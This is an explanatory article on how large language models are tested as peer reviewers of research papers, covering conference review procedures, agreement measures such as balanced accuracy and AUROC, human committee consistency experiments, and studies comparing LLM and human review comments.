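# Using large language model agents to evaluate research papers: feedback, ratings and accept-or-reject decisions

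## How papers are judged and how an automated judge is tested

In peer review, researchers read a new paper in their field, comment on it, and advise a journal or conference whether to publish it. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can also read a paper, write comments, rate it on the venue's scale, and recommend accepting or rejecting it. An LLM reviewer is a language model, or a multi-step system built on one, that produces some or all of these comments, ratings and recommendations. Researchers mostly test LLM reviewers by comparing their output with what human reviewers wrote, scored and decided about the same papers, so the quality of the test depends on the quality of the human reviews and decisions.

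Most of this research concerns machine learning, a field that publishes largely through conferences and has more papers than it can comfortably review. The 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 19,525 valid submissions and based its decisions on 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people (ICLR, 2026).

### From submission to decision

ICLR and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) review papers in much the same way. Several reviewers independently review each submission without knowing who wrote it. On the NeurIPS 2026 form, reviewers write a summary, strengths and weaknesses, and questions for the authors, and they score quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4. They also give an overall rating from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 to 5.

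The authors then reply. At ICLR they may also upload a revised paper during the discussion, while NeurIPS allows only written replies and bases its decision on the original submission. Reviewers are supposed to keep an open mind at this stage. In its reviewer guide, ICLR asks them for an initial recommendation and, after the discussion, a final one that explains what did or did not change their view.

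An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and the authors' replies, writes a summary called a meta-review, and recommends a decision. More senior chairs check the recommendations against one another. NeurIPS tells area chairs not to focus too much on the scores and lets them overrule a unanimous set of reviewers if they justify it as thoroughly as a full review, so the decision is not an average of the ratings. In a 2026 pilot, NeurIPS had area chairs write a first meta-review before the authors replied, listing the concerns that could change the outcome. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*, which announced the pilot, says the area chairs' judgment "largely determines our program". An LLM that reads only the original submission is therefore tested against a decision based partly on material it was not given.

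Accepted papers fall into tiers. Most are posters, which their authors present at a stand in a hall. A smaller group are spotlights, and a few are oral presentations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, used 7,158 papers from ICLR 2024: 86 orals, 363 spotlights, 1,786 posters, and 4,923 that were rejected or that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Researchers can use the tiers to test whether a reviewer can tell an excellent paper from an adequate one, which may be harder than telling an adequate paper from a bad one. Not every year has all three tiers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found 224 orals, 5,128 posters and no spotlight tier in the ICLR 2026 records.

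The acceptance rate depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR reports 27.4% for 2026, which is 5,355 acceptances out of all 19,525 submissions. But authors withdrew 5,042 papers, and the organizers rejected 779 without review for rule violations. Among the 13,763 papers that got a decision, the rate was 39%. A model that accepts 40% of papers looks lenient compared with the 27.4% rate but about right compared with the 39% rate.

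### Why the data come from OpenReview

Both conferences handle submissions through the website OpenReview. The site is valuable to researchers because ICLR posts reviews publicly while the process is still running and keeps papers and reviews online afterwards, including those of rejected and withdrawn submissions. *Gen-Review* (2025) drew 32,652 papers and 124,615 human reviews from this archive. It used ICLR partly because a fair test of an LLM reviewer must include rejected papers to show how the reviewer treats weaker work.

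NeurIPS is a poorer source for that reason. It publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but a rejected paper appears only if its authors opt in. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, a page on a conference statistics site, lists 5,526 papers, of which only 251 were rejected. Authors who opt in are probably not typical either. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of LLM reviewing behavior, had the same shortage, with rejections making up 5% of its NeurIPS data, so it sampled accepted and rejected papers in equal numbers.

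Where a field keeps its reviews closed, researchers have to guess which papers were rejected. In *Unveiling the Sentinels*, Niu, Xue and Pöpper (2023) wanted to predict acceptance at the four leading computer security conferences, which do not release rejected submissions. They used preprints as stand-ins, such as early drafts of papers that later appeared at lower-ranked conferences, or old preprints that were never published elsewhere. Most of their "rejected" papers were these old unpublished preprints, and nobody knows how many of them were ever submitted to the four conferences.

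So ICLR dominates, and conclusions about LLM reviewers are largely based on it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) added the journal *Nature Communications* to its test set to include a second kind of review process. Public papers, reviews and decisions may also have been in a model's training data, which is why *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports results separately for papers from before and after its model's knowledge cutoff. Human reviewers have also begun to use LLMs, so recent "human" reviews may be partly machine-written. For this reason, the benchmark *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) mixed review cycles from before and after 2023.

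Many recent studies use data from ICLR 2026, where someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview during the discussion period and released the names of authors and reviewers. After reports of threats and collusion, the organizers reset every rating to its value before the authors' replies and assigned new area chairs. That year's ratings therefore record reviewers' first impressions, while the decisions take some account of the discussion.

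### What an LLM reviewer is and what it returns

The simplest LLM reviewer is a single prompt containing the paper's text and some version of the venue's review form, which the model fills in. A fixed format makes the output easier to compare with the official reviews. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, for example, has its models return a rating, a confidence score, strengths and weaknesses, so that each field has a counterpart in those reviews.

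A staged system breaks the work into steps and gives the model tools. The model might search for related work in one step, check a calculation in another, and write the review from the results in a later one. The AI conference AAAI ran such a system on its 2026 submissions.

A panel copies the structure of a committee. In the usual design, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, several LLM agents review the paper independently, and another agent merges their reviews into a meta-review. The decision comes either from that agent or from the merged rating. *The AI Scientist* (2024), a system meant to automate whole research projects, used five reviews and a model acting as area chair. Its developer, Sakana AI, kept this arrangement in a later version that follows the official NeurIPS guidelines. *ReviewerToo* (2025) instead gives the panel members different personas, some permissive and some critical,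 and a meta-reviewer combines their reviews. Panel members are independent in a weaker sense than human committee members, since they may all be copies of one model.

The comments, rating and verdict from any automated judge can differ in quality. Authors can use a comment about a missing experiment even if the accompanying rating is far too high. Zhang and colleagues, summing up earlier research, wrote that LLMs give valuable feedback that overlaps substantially with human reviews but often struggle to assign reasonable ratings and make sound decisions. Testing comments requires people to read them or some method of matching them against human comments. Ratings and verdicts are easier to test because they can be counted directly, and most of the statistics in this literature concern them.

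### Measures of agreement

An invented example illustrates the measures for verdicts. A conference receives 1,000 submissions, and its human committee accepts 300. An LLM reviewer accepts 240 of those 300 papers and 490 of the 700 that the committee rejected.

Sensitivity is the share of human-accepted papers that the model also accepts, here 240 out of 300, or 80%. Specificity is the share of human-rejected papers that the model also rejects, here 210 out of 700, or 30%. Accuracy is the share of all papers on which the model and committee agree, here 450 out of 1,000, or 45%. A rule that rejects every paper would be useless, yet its accuracy would be 70%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging sensitivity and specificity. The model's balanced accuracy is 55%, compared with 50% for any rule that ignores the papers.

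| Judge (invented data) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The LLM reviewer | 80% | 30% | 45% | 55% | 0.47 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 100% | 70% | 50% | 0 |
| Accept everything | 100% | 0% | 30% | 50% | 0.46 |

The last column gives the F1 score, which many papers report. It is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of the model's acceptances that the committee also accepted (240 of 730, or 33%). F1 ignores correct rejections, so lenient reviewers score well, and the model barely beats a rule that accepts everything. F1 also depends heavily on the mix of papers. In a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, accepting everything yields an F1 of 0.67. Studies often use mixes like this. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* tested 100 orals, 100 posters and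 100 rejected papers, matched by topic, so two thirds of its sample were acceptances. Accuracy and F1 from such a sample do not carry over to a real pool of submissions.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge accepts, divided by the largest possible improvement over chance. The invented model scores 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar idea to larger groups of raters, and *PRAIB* uses it to show that human reviewers of the same paper agree fairly little.

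The invented model accepts 730 papers where the committee accepts 300. A stricter cut-off, such as accepting only papers rated 7 or more instead of 6 or more, would reduce this skew toward acceptance, but it wouldn't make the ratings any better at distinguishing between papers. If the ratings were pure noise, about 219 of the 730 papers would be ones the committee accepted, and overall accuracy would be 41%. Raising the cut-off until only 300 papers passed would leave about 90 that the committee accepted, and accuracy would rise to 58%. Balanced accuracy would be 50% in both cases, because sensitivity would fall by as much as specificity rose.

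Discrimination is the tendency of stronger papers to get higher ratings than weaker ones, wherever the cut-off lies. Ratings that are pure noise lack it. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the share of rejected papers that the model lets through, at every possible cut-off. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher rating than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports 0.71 for the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ICLR 2026 papers. With a moderate value like that, a good cut-off can help, but the choice only determines which errors the model makes. Score compression, the use of a few values for nearly all papers, limits even that choice, because no cut-off can separate tied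 papers.

A reviewer is well calibrated if its 6 means the same as a 6 from the venue's human reviewers. The simplest check is the rating gap, which is the model's rating minus the mean human rating of the same paper, averaged over papers. If humans average 5.0 and a model averages 6.5 (again invented numbers), the gap is 1.5 points. Subtracting 1.5 from each of the model's ratings would close the gap without changing the order of the papers. A model that gave every paper 5.0 would also have no gap, but it would not discriminate between better and worse papers.

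Measures of closeness can hide this. *Style over Substance?* also computed an alignment score, which is 1 minus the distance between two ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For each paper, it held out one human reviewer and compared both that person's rating and the model's with the average of the remaining reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882 and the held-out humans 0.835. A reviewer who always stays near the middle of the scale will usually be closer to an average than one with a definite opinion, so the model's higher score does not show that it judges papers better than people do.

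The same study used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between a predicted probability of acceptance and the outcome (1 for accept, 0 for reject). It converted ratings to probabilities by fitting a curve to the actual decisions, a technique called Platt scaling. With these probabilities, all three models it tested beat a forecast that gave every paper the same probability. This shows that the ratings carry some information about decisions. It doesn't show whether the raw ratings were too high or too low, because the fitting corrects for that.

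### How well human committees agree with each other

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how well a second group of humans would have done. NeurIPS has measured this twice, by sending about a tenth of its submissions through two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment as program chairs and described it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They split the reviewers at random into two groups, and 166 papers completed both processes. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%).

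*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports the 2021 repeat, which covered 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, compared with the 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The measures defined above can be calculated from these results by treating one committee as the standard and the other as the judge being tested.

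| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Sensitivity | 51% | 49% |
| Specificity | 82% | 85% |
| Balanced accuracy | 67% | 67% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The results from the two years agree closely, although the 2014 sample was small. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that a second committee would also accept 51% of the papers the first accepted, give or take 13 percentage points.

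This is the usual human benchmark for LLM reviewers, but papers derive different numbers from it. The raw agreement in 2021 was 77%. *The AI Scientist* cites a human accuracy of 73%, while *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* gets 66% after equalizing the numbers of accepted and rejected papers. A model's accuracy should be compared with the human figure based on the same proportion of accepted papers.

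Much of the disagreement seems to come from honest differences of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence modeled each 2014 rating as the sum of the paper's quality as seen by all reviewers, an offset for how harsh or generous the reviewer is, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The variances were 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for personal opinion. After the offset is removed, personal opinion accounts for about half of the remaining variance. If one LLM rates every paper, a constant offset can be removed by subtracting one number. Idiosyncrasies in the model's ratings are harder to remove and, unlike those of human reviewers, may recur on paper after paper.

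A model could also agree with a committee more than a second committee does, simply because its ratings are less noisy, even if it detects nothing in the papers that the reviewers missed. The average ratings from the two 2014 committees correlated at 0.55. If each committee's average is a shared judgment plus its own independent noise, a judge that captured only the shared judgment would correlate with either committee at the square root of 0.55, or about 0.74.

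Consistency alone is even weaker evidence. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers based on their number of references would agree perfectly and be wrong. *APRES* (2026), which describes an LLM system for revising and evaluating papers, found that many pairs of LLM committees disagreed less often than the human committees of 2014 and 2021. It concluded that its pipeline gives a more reliable signal of a paper's quality. The experiment supports the claim that the pipeline is less random, but not the claim about quality, because models with similar training can make the same mistake every time.

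Review decisions are difficult to check against anything outside the review process. Cortes and Lawrence could only use citations, an imperfect measure of a paper's worth. After seven years, the ratings of accepted 2014 papers had no detectable correlation with their citation counts (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but detectable, at 0.22. The reviewers had apparently been better at recognizing weak papers than at ranking strong ones. One rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted papers, and an LLM reviewer that agreed with every human decision would have rejected it too.

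## How useful readers find the written feedback

Researchers have tested LLM comments by counting how many of them human reviewers also made, and by asking readers how good the comments are. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did both. They compared comments by GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with human reviews of 3,096 papers from 15 *Nature* family journals and 1,709 ICLR papers. They also surveyed researchers who had received GPT-4's comments on their own work.

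### Counting shared comments

The *Nature*-family papers had all been accepted, while the ICLR set included rejected and withdrawn papers. GPT-4 could read only the first 6,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each paper and could not see the figures. That limit was longer than an average ICLR paper but only about half the length of an average *Nature*-family paper. In a single pass, GPT-4 wrote an outline covering significance and novelty, reasons to accept, reasons to reject, and suggestions for improvement.

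GPT-4 also compared its reviews with the human ones. It first reduced each review to a list of criticisms. It then paired criticisms from the two lists that made the same point and graded each pair's similarity from 5 to 10. The researchers kept only pairs graded 7 ("strongly related") or higher, because people often disagreed with the lower grades. When the researchers checked both steps by hand, the extraction had an F1 score of 0.968 on a sample of 639 reviews, and the matching had an F1 score of 0.824 on 12,035 pairs of comments. About 22% of the matches GPT-4 reported were wrong, and it missed about 12% of the real ones.

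The hit rate measures overlap as the share of one reviewer's comments that a second reviewer also made. If GPT-4 makes ten comments on a paper and a human reviewer makes three of the same ones, the hit rate is 30%. To compare two humans, the researchers used only as many of the first person's comments as GPT-4 had made on that paper, so that a difference in length would not distort the result.

| Comments compared | *Nature* family | ICLR |
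|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with one human reviewer | 30.85% | 39.23% |
| One human reviewer with another | 28.58% | 35.25% |
| GPT-4 with a human review of a different paper | 0.43% | 3.91% |
| GPT-4 with any of the paper's human reviewers | 57.55% | 77.18% |

GPT-4 agreed with a human reviewer slightly more often than another human did. Matching errors affect both figures, so the comparison is more reliable than either figure alone. In the version of the study published in *NEJM AI*, Liang and colleagues reported similar patterns for the journal *eLife* and for health-science papers.

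The third row is a control for generic comments, since a model could score well by telling every author to add experiments and discuss limitations. The researchers paired GPT-4's comments on one paper with the human reviews of another from the same journal and subject category, or from the same year of ICLR. The overlap almost disappeared, so GPT-4 was not writing interchangeable reviews. The control is worse at detecting stock requests that include details from the paper, such as a call for more datasets that names suitable ones.

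GPT-4 and human reviewers emphasized different things. In a sample of ICLR papers, Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was 2.19 times as likely as humans to ask for experiments on more datasets. Humans were 6.71 times as likely as GPT-4 to ask for ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research 7.27 times as often as humans did, but humans commented on its novelty 10.69 times as often as GPT-4. An author who relied on GPT-4 alone would have heard little about whether the idea was new, which is a large part of what a conference reviewer has to decide.

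### What overlap cannot show

A shared comment may be wrong, because two reviewers can misread the same paragraph. A comment that nobody else made counts as a miss in the hit rate, whether it is wrong or the best one in the review. The human baseline is also low, and GPT-4 reaching it shows only that GPT-4 agreed with reviewers about as often as they agree with each other.

About 31% of GPT-4's comments on *Nature*-family papers matched those of a given reviewer, but GPT-4 made only 11% of the comments that only one reviewer had raised, 21% of those that two had raised and 32% of those that three or more had raised. At ICLR the corresponding figures were 15%, 26% and 39%. In both cases GPT-4 was better at finding widely shared concerns than individual ones, but it still missed most of those that three or more reviewers had raised.

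The survey measures usefulness more directly. It had 308 respondents from 110 US institutions, working in AI and computational biology. Of these, 57.4% found GPT-4's comments helpful or very helpful, though only 7.1% chose "very helpful". Asked to compare the comments with human feedback, 17.5% considered them inferior, 41.9% found them less helpful than many human reviews but more helpful than some, 20.1% found them about equal, and 20.4% found them more helpful. The study's headline figure, that 82.4% found GPT-4 more beneficial than at least some human reviewers, combines the last three groups, and about half of those people found it less helpful than many human reviewers.

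Almost two thirds of the respondents said that GPT-4 had, at least to some extent, raised points that people had overlooked or underemphasized. Others complained that the comments were vague, and one said they lacked the "in-depth critique of model architecture and design" that a specialist would have offered. The respondents had volunteered to try the tool and knew that a machine had written the comments. Liang and colleagues warn that such volunteers are probably more interested in AI than most researchers.

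### Rating criticisms one at a time

Someone who knows the subject has to check comments against the paper to tell whether they are right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 *Nature*-family papers in their own subfields. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and for those with at least some significance, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

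The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from three LLM reviewers, which could search the web and open the manuscript's supplementary files and code. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviews of each paper as benchmarks.

| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
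| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

All three models were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more significant. On the combined measure in the last column, GPT-5.2 scored clearly higher than the best human, and the other two models did not differ significantly from the best human. Most of the models' incorrect criticisms came from a weak grasp of a subfield's methods, losing track of material across long papers and supplementary files, or exaggerating minor problems.

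Kim and colleagues limited each LLM reviewer to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8. They regard the limit as a stricter test for the models, but it could equally have helped them, because a reviewer limited to five points will drop the trivial ones. Authors wasted less time per comment with GPT-5.2, but the best human reviewers' criticisms received 544 fully positive ratings in total, about twice GPT-5.2's 259. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the best human's 48.6% of the time, and those of the other two models a little over 30% of the time.

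The models' advantage is mainly in significance, which is also the hardest quality to rate consistently. When two scientists rated the same criticisms, they agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time but on the level of significance only 59.9%.

In the same study, about 26% of the models' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, close to the 84.4% for criticisms that did have one, though the unmatched criticisms were somewhat less important on average. A model can therefore have a low hit rate and still make many valid comments.

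Overlap can also make reviews look more alike than they are. One LLM reviewer criticized 64.2% of the places in a paper that a given human reviewer had criticized, compared with 43.8% for a second human. But it made the same criticism only slightly more often than the second human did (27.1% against 25.8%). Counting any two criticisms of the same figure or equation as a match would have shown a large gain in agreement, even where the reviewers were raising different objections.

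### Paid experts against Claude Opus 4.8

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the most lopsided result in favor of LLM comments. It uses data from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on draft papers before journal submission. The data cover all 124 eligible submissions from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews (ten papers had two). These reviews set a high standard, because the service asks reviewers to read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages, and good work makes another paid assignment likely. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high.

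Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper under two conditions. In the matched condition, it received the anonymized manuscript and the human reviewers' instructions, and had no tools. In the tuned condition, it received a prompt written for the purpose and could search the web, which it did 12.4 times per review on average. King and Worthington wrote that prompt before any judging and left the judging criteria out of it.

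The main judge was GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, which did not make the model under test. It compared the two reviews overall and in whichever of seven areas applied to the paper, such as methods, framing and sources. GPT-5.5 saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). This guards against a model's tendency to favor whichever text comes first.

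Claude's tuned reviews won 132 of the 134 pairs, and the other two had no consistent winner. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) notes that a chart in the paper appears to show 134 wins instead, but the discrepancy makes little practical difference. The win rate shows that the advantage was consistent but not how large it was, because a review that is always slightly better also wins every time.

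An AI judge may simply favor AI writing. King and Worthington tried to rule this out by rewriting the human reviews in Claude's style, and Claude's advantage remained. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the advantage also held among reviews of similar length. These checks address style and length, but two models from different companies could still have similar standards for what a good review contains.

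Human judges are a better check on that. Three former editors of major journals each compared ten pairs of reviews without knowing who had written which, and chose Claude's in 26 of 30 cases. If the 30 judgments were independent, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 70% and 95%, which is still a clear preference. But EconoTimes points out that the editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge whether a review was thorough, clear and plausible, but not easily whether it was right or had missed the paper's main flaw. GPT-5.5 also worked from the reviews alone in the main comparison. Dolan reports that when King and Worthington later gave it the full manuscripts, it chose Claude's review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

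King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. Of the 1,039 assessments of Claude's matched reviews, 57 (5.5%) found an error, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviews. Claude also cited no fabricated sources.

This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that the best human reviewers were right more often than any model. The two studies covered different models and fields, and they also defined errors differently. King and Worthington counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, so claims that the manuscript couldn't settle were not errors. A reviewer can describe a paper accurately and still demand an analysis that makes no sense in that subfield. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study could mark such a criticism as incorrect, but a check against the manuscript would often miss it.

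*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several objections from other researchers. King and Worthington describe a mixed set of papers that includes purely qualitative studies, but the critics found almost only quantitative and empirical work. An LLM generated the categories for comparing the reviews, and nobody measured how well they would match categories written by people. The editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. Erz still credits the study with a wide range of robustness checks and says he finds LLMs excellent at reviewing papers. The objection about expertise seems the most serious, because neither kind of judge could replace a specialist who knows the paper.

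Readers preferred Claude's feedback, but the study doesn't show whether Claude would recommend the right papers for publication. The reviewers were supposed to help the author revise, and the service told them not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal or met a given standard. Turner likewise argues that the results support using AI to improve papers, while an accountable editor should still decide what to publish. King and Worthington also did not measure whether revisions based on either kind of review made the papers better.

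### Two journal comparisons that disagree

Two other studies from 2026 compared LLM and human reviews of manuscripts at medical journals, and they reached opposite conclusions. In the *Postgraduate Medical Journal*, Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared reviews of 119 *BMJ Open* articles and found that the human reports raised more detailed and more varied substantive points than ChatGPT's. They concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgment and awareness of context.

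The results of *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) favored the models over human reviewers. The study used 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, half of them accepted and half rejected, with 77 human reviews. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini wrote another 41 reviews in "deep research" mode, in which a model works through a task in many steps. Two investigators rewrote all 118 reviews in one format, removing headings and numbered lists that might reveal that a model had written them. Two editors then scored each review from 0 to 2 on seven qualities without knowing its origin.

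The LLM reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. According to the study, the models did better on focus, balance, suggestions, precision and conclusiveness, with the largest gaps in balance and precision. They also had a modest lead in comprehension of the manuscript and were about as polite as the human reviewers. But their verdicts matched the journal's decision on only 67.5% of manuscripts, compared with 71.9% for the majority view of the human reviewers.

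Zancanaro and colleagues acknowledge that the editors might have recognized the machine-written reviews, and they did not assess how closely the two editors agreed. The models also averaged about 1.9 on most qualities, which left little room for higher scores on the three-point scale. Even so, the human reviews were an ordinary, unselected set, like those an editor receives.

A difference in field probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since both studies used medical manuscripts. A third study makes that explanation even less likely. *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, used submissions to *The BMJ*, which has the same publisher as *BMJ Open*. An experienced editor scored the reviews on a standard questionnaire with a five-point scale. LLM reviews averaged 4.12 for identifying strengths and weaknesses and 4.00 for constructiveness,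 compared with 2.70 and 3.00 for human reviews. These results are preliminary and cover only five manuscripts, with 25 LLM reviews and ten human ones.

The choice of model and prompt may explain part of the difference. ChatGPT has run on many models, and a deep research mode gives a model more opportunity to check its points than a quick answer does. But Alahdab and colleagues used a single prompt with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which were old by 2026, and the editor still preferred the models' reviews in several respects. A good score from an editor does not seem to require a strong model or an elaborate setup.

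The judges' criteria probably matter more. The editors in the cardiology and *BMJ* studies scored whole reviews for qualities such as balance, constructiveness and a clear conclusion. Rajakumar and colleagues compared the substance of the points, including how varied they were. An editor can give full marks to a tidy, complete and courteous review that makes fewer distinct points than a blunt specialist would. Kim and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because a higher share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were good, but the best human made more good criticisms.

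The judge's knowledge of the subject may matter too. Kim and colleagues' specialists rated Claude Opus 4.5 at least as highly as the best human reviewer in about a third of comparisons. In King and Worthington's study, editors chose Claude Opus 4.8 over well-paid experts in 87% of comparisons, and GPT-5.5 chose it in nearly all of them. Some of the difference could come from progress between the two versions of Claude, but the judges, papers and instructions also differed. Separating these causes would require specialists, editors and models to judge the same set of reviews.

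The comments are meant for authors, but apart from Liang and colleagues' volunteers, authors have had little chance to judge them in these comparisons. Alahdab and colleagues plan to extend their study to 200 submissions at four BMJ journals and ask the authors what they thought of both the LLM and the human reviews of their manuscripts.

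## Whether criticism changes with the quality of the paper

An LLM reviewer can make good comments on a paper and still give it the wrong verdict. Suppose it finds six faults in each of two papers. Both papers lack an ablation and a comparison with an important rival method, and both have confusing notation, an unlabeled graph and a missing citation. The first paper's sixth fault is that it uses only one dataset. The second paper's is that the researchers trained their model on some of the test data, so the main result means nothing. All twelve comments are correct and useful to the authors, but the first paper needs a few more experiments, while the second has no result to publish. A reviewer that gives every fault about the same weight will rate the two papers alike.

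Researchers have looked for signs of this problem by checking whether reviewers criticize weak papers more than strong ones.

### How human criticism changes

Human reviewers criticize weaker papers more, though often only slightly. In the human reviews that *PRAIB* analyzed, rejected papers had 5.93 weaknesses on average and accepted papers had 5.24. The standard deviation across reviews was 4.40, so you can't tell much about any one paper from the number of weaknesses a reviewer lists.

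Human reviewers added far more technical detail to their criticism when a paper was weak, while GPT-4o added little. In *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) selected 1,683 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from the top, middle and bottom of the ratings, leaving out those whose reviewers disagreed strongly. They counted the scientific terms in each review, such as the names of methods, tasks and metrics. For ICLR 2025, the weaknesses section of human reviews had 9.12 terms for good papers and 13.68 for weak ones, an increase of 50%. In GPT-4o's reviews, the count rose only from 3.70 to 3.91, or 5.7%. Human reviewers also wrote less about the strengths of weak papers, while GPT-4o wrote slightly more. Li and colleagues found similar patterns in four other models, all old by 2026.

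Counting terms is an indirect measure, because a fatal objection may take only one sentence. The comparison also favors the human reviewers, because the papers were sorted by their own ratings. Someone who gives a paper 3 out of 10 will naturally write more about what is wrong with it.

*LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024) suggests that human reviewers often sense a paper's overall quality first and, if they intend to reject it, collect weaknesses to justify the decision, whereas LLMs make superficial criticisms of good and bad papers alike. The study offered this as an explanation for the errors it had found in reviews, but did not test it. If this explanation is right, a human reviewer's long list of faults is partly a result of the decision to reject the paper, not just the reason for it.

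### What PRISM measured

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, made a more detailed comparison. They used 600 papers, 200 each from ICLR 2026, NeurIPS 2025 and the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, of which 404 were accepted papers and 196 rejected ones. Five LLM review systems, mostly running on small open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, reviewed every paper. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, divided the human and LLM reviews into individual points and labeled them. Formulas then turned the labels into scores on four dimensions:

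- Depth of analysis combines the share of a review's statements that give evidence with the quality of that evidence. Vague evidence scores 0, a reference to something in the paper scores 1, and a reference to outside work scores 2.
- Novelty assessment measures how well earlier papers, found by an automatic search, support the reviewer's comments on originality.
- Flaw identification and prioritization measures what share of a paper's known flaws the reviewer found, and whether the review puts the serious ones first.
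- Constructiveness averages five ratings of each comment, for actionability, specificity, justification, proposed solutions and tone.

Nobody knows how many flaws a paper has, so Phan and colleagues pooled the criticisms from each paper's human and LLM reviews. Gemini checked each criticism against the paper, discarded the invalid ones, and labeled the rest critical or minor. A flaw is critical if fixing it takes new experiments, a revised proof or a change to a central claim, and minor if editing the text can fix it. A reviewer's score is the share of the pooled flaws it found, so finding two of three critical flaws gives a score of 0.667.

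| Reviewer | Critical flaws found | Minor flaws found | Critical: accepted minus rejected | Minor: accepted minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.311 | 0.253 | −0.049 | −0.018 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.644 | 0.470 | −0.058 | −0.008 |
| DeepReview | 0.349 | 0.231 | +0.005 | −0.002 |
| TreeReview | 0.245 | 0.316 | +0.043 | −0.030 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.223 | 0.179 | +0.018 | −0.004 |
| SEA | 0.197 | 0.208 | −0.005 | −0.007 |

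Human reviewers found a larger share of the pooled critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, by 4.9 percentage points (a difference of −0.049). For a paper with ten critical flaws in its pool, that is about half a flaw. The difference for minor flaws was −0.018, or less than a fifth of a flaw for every ten in the pool.

Both differences in the human reviews are statistically significant but small. The difference for critical flaws is about 0.3 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rejected paper would have a higher critical-flaw score than a randomly chosen accepted one about 59% of the time, against 50% by chance. Phan and colleagues describe human reviews as predictive of the decision, but some connection was inevitable because area chairs read those reviews before deciding.

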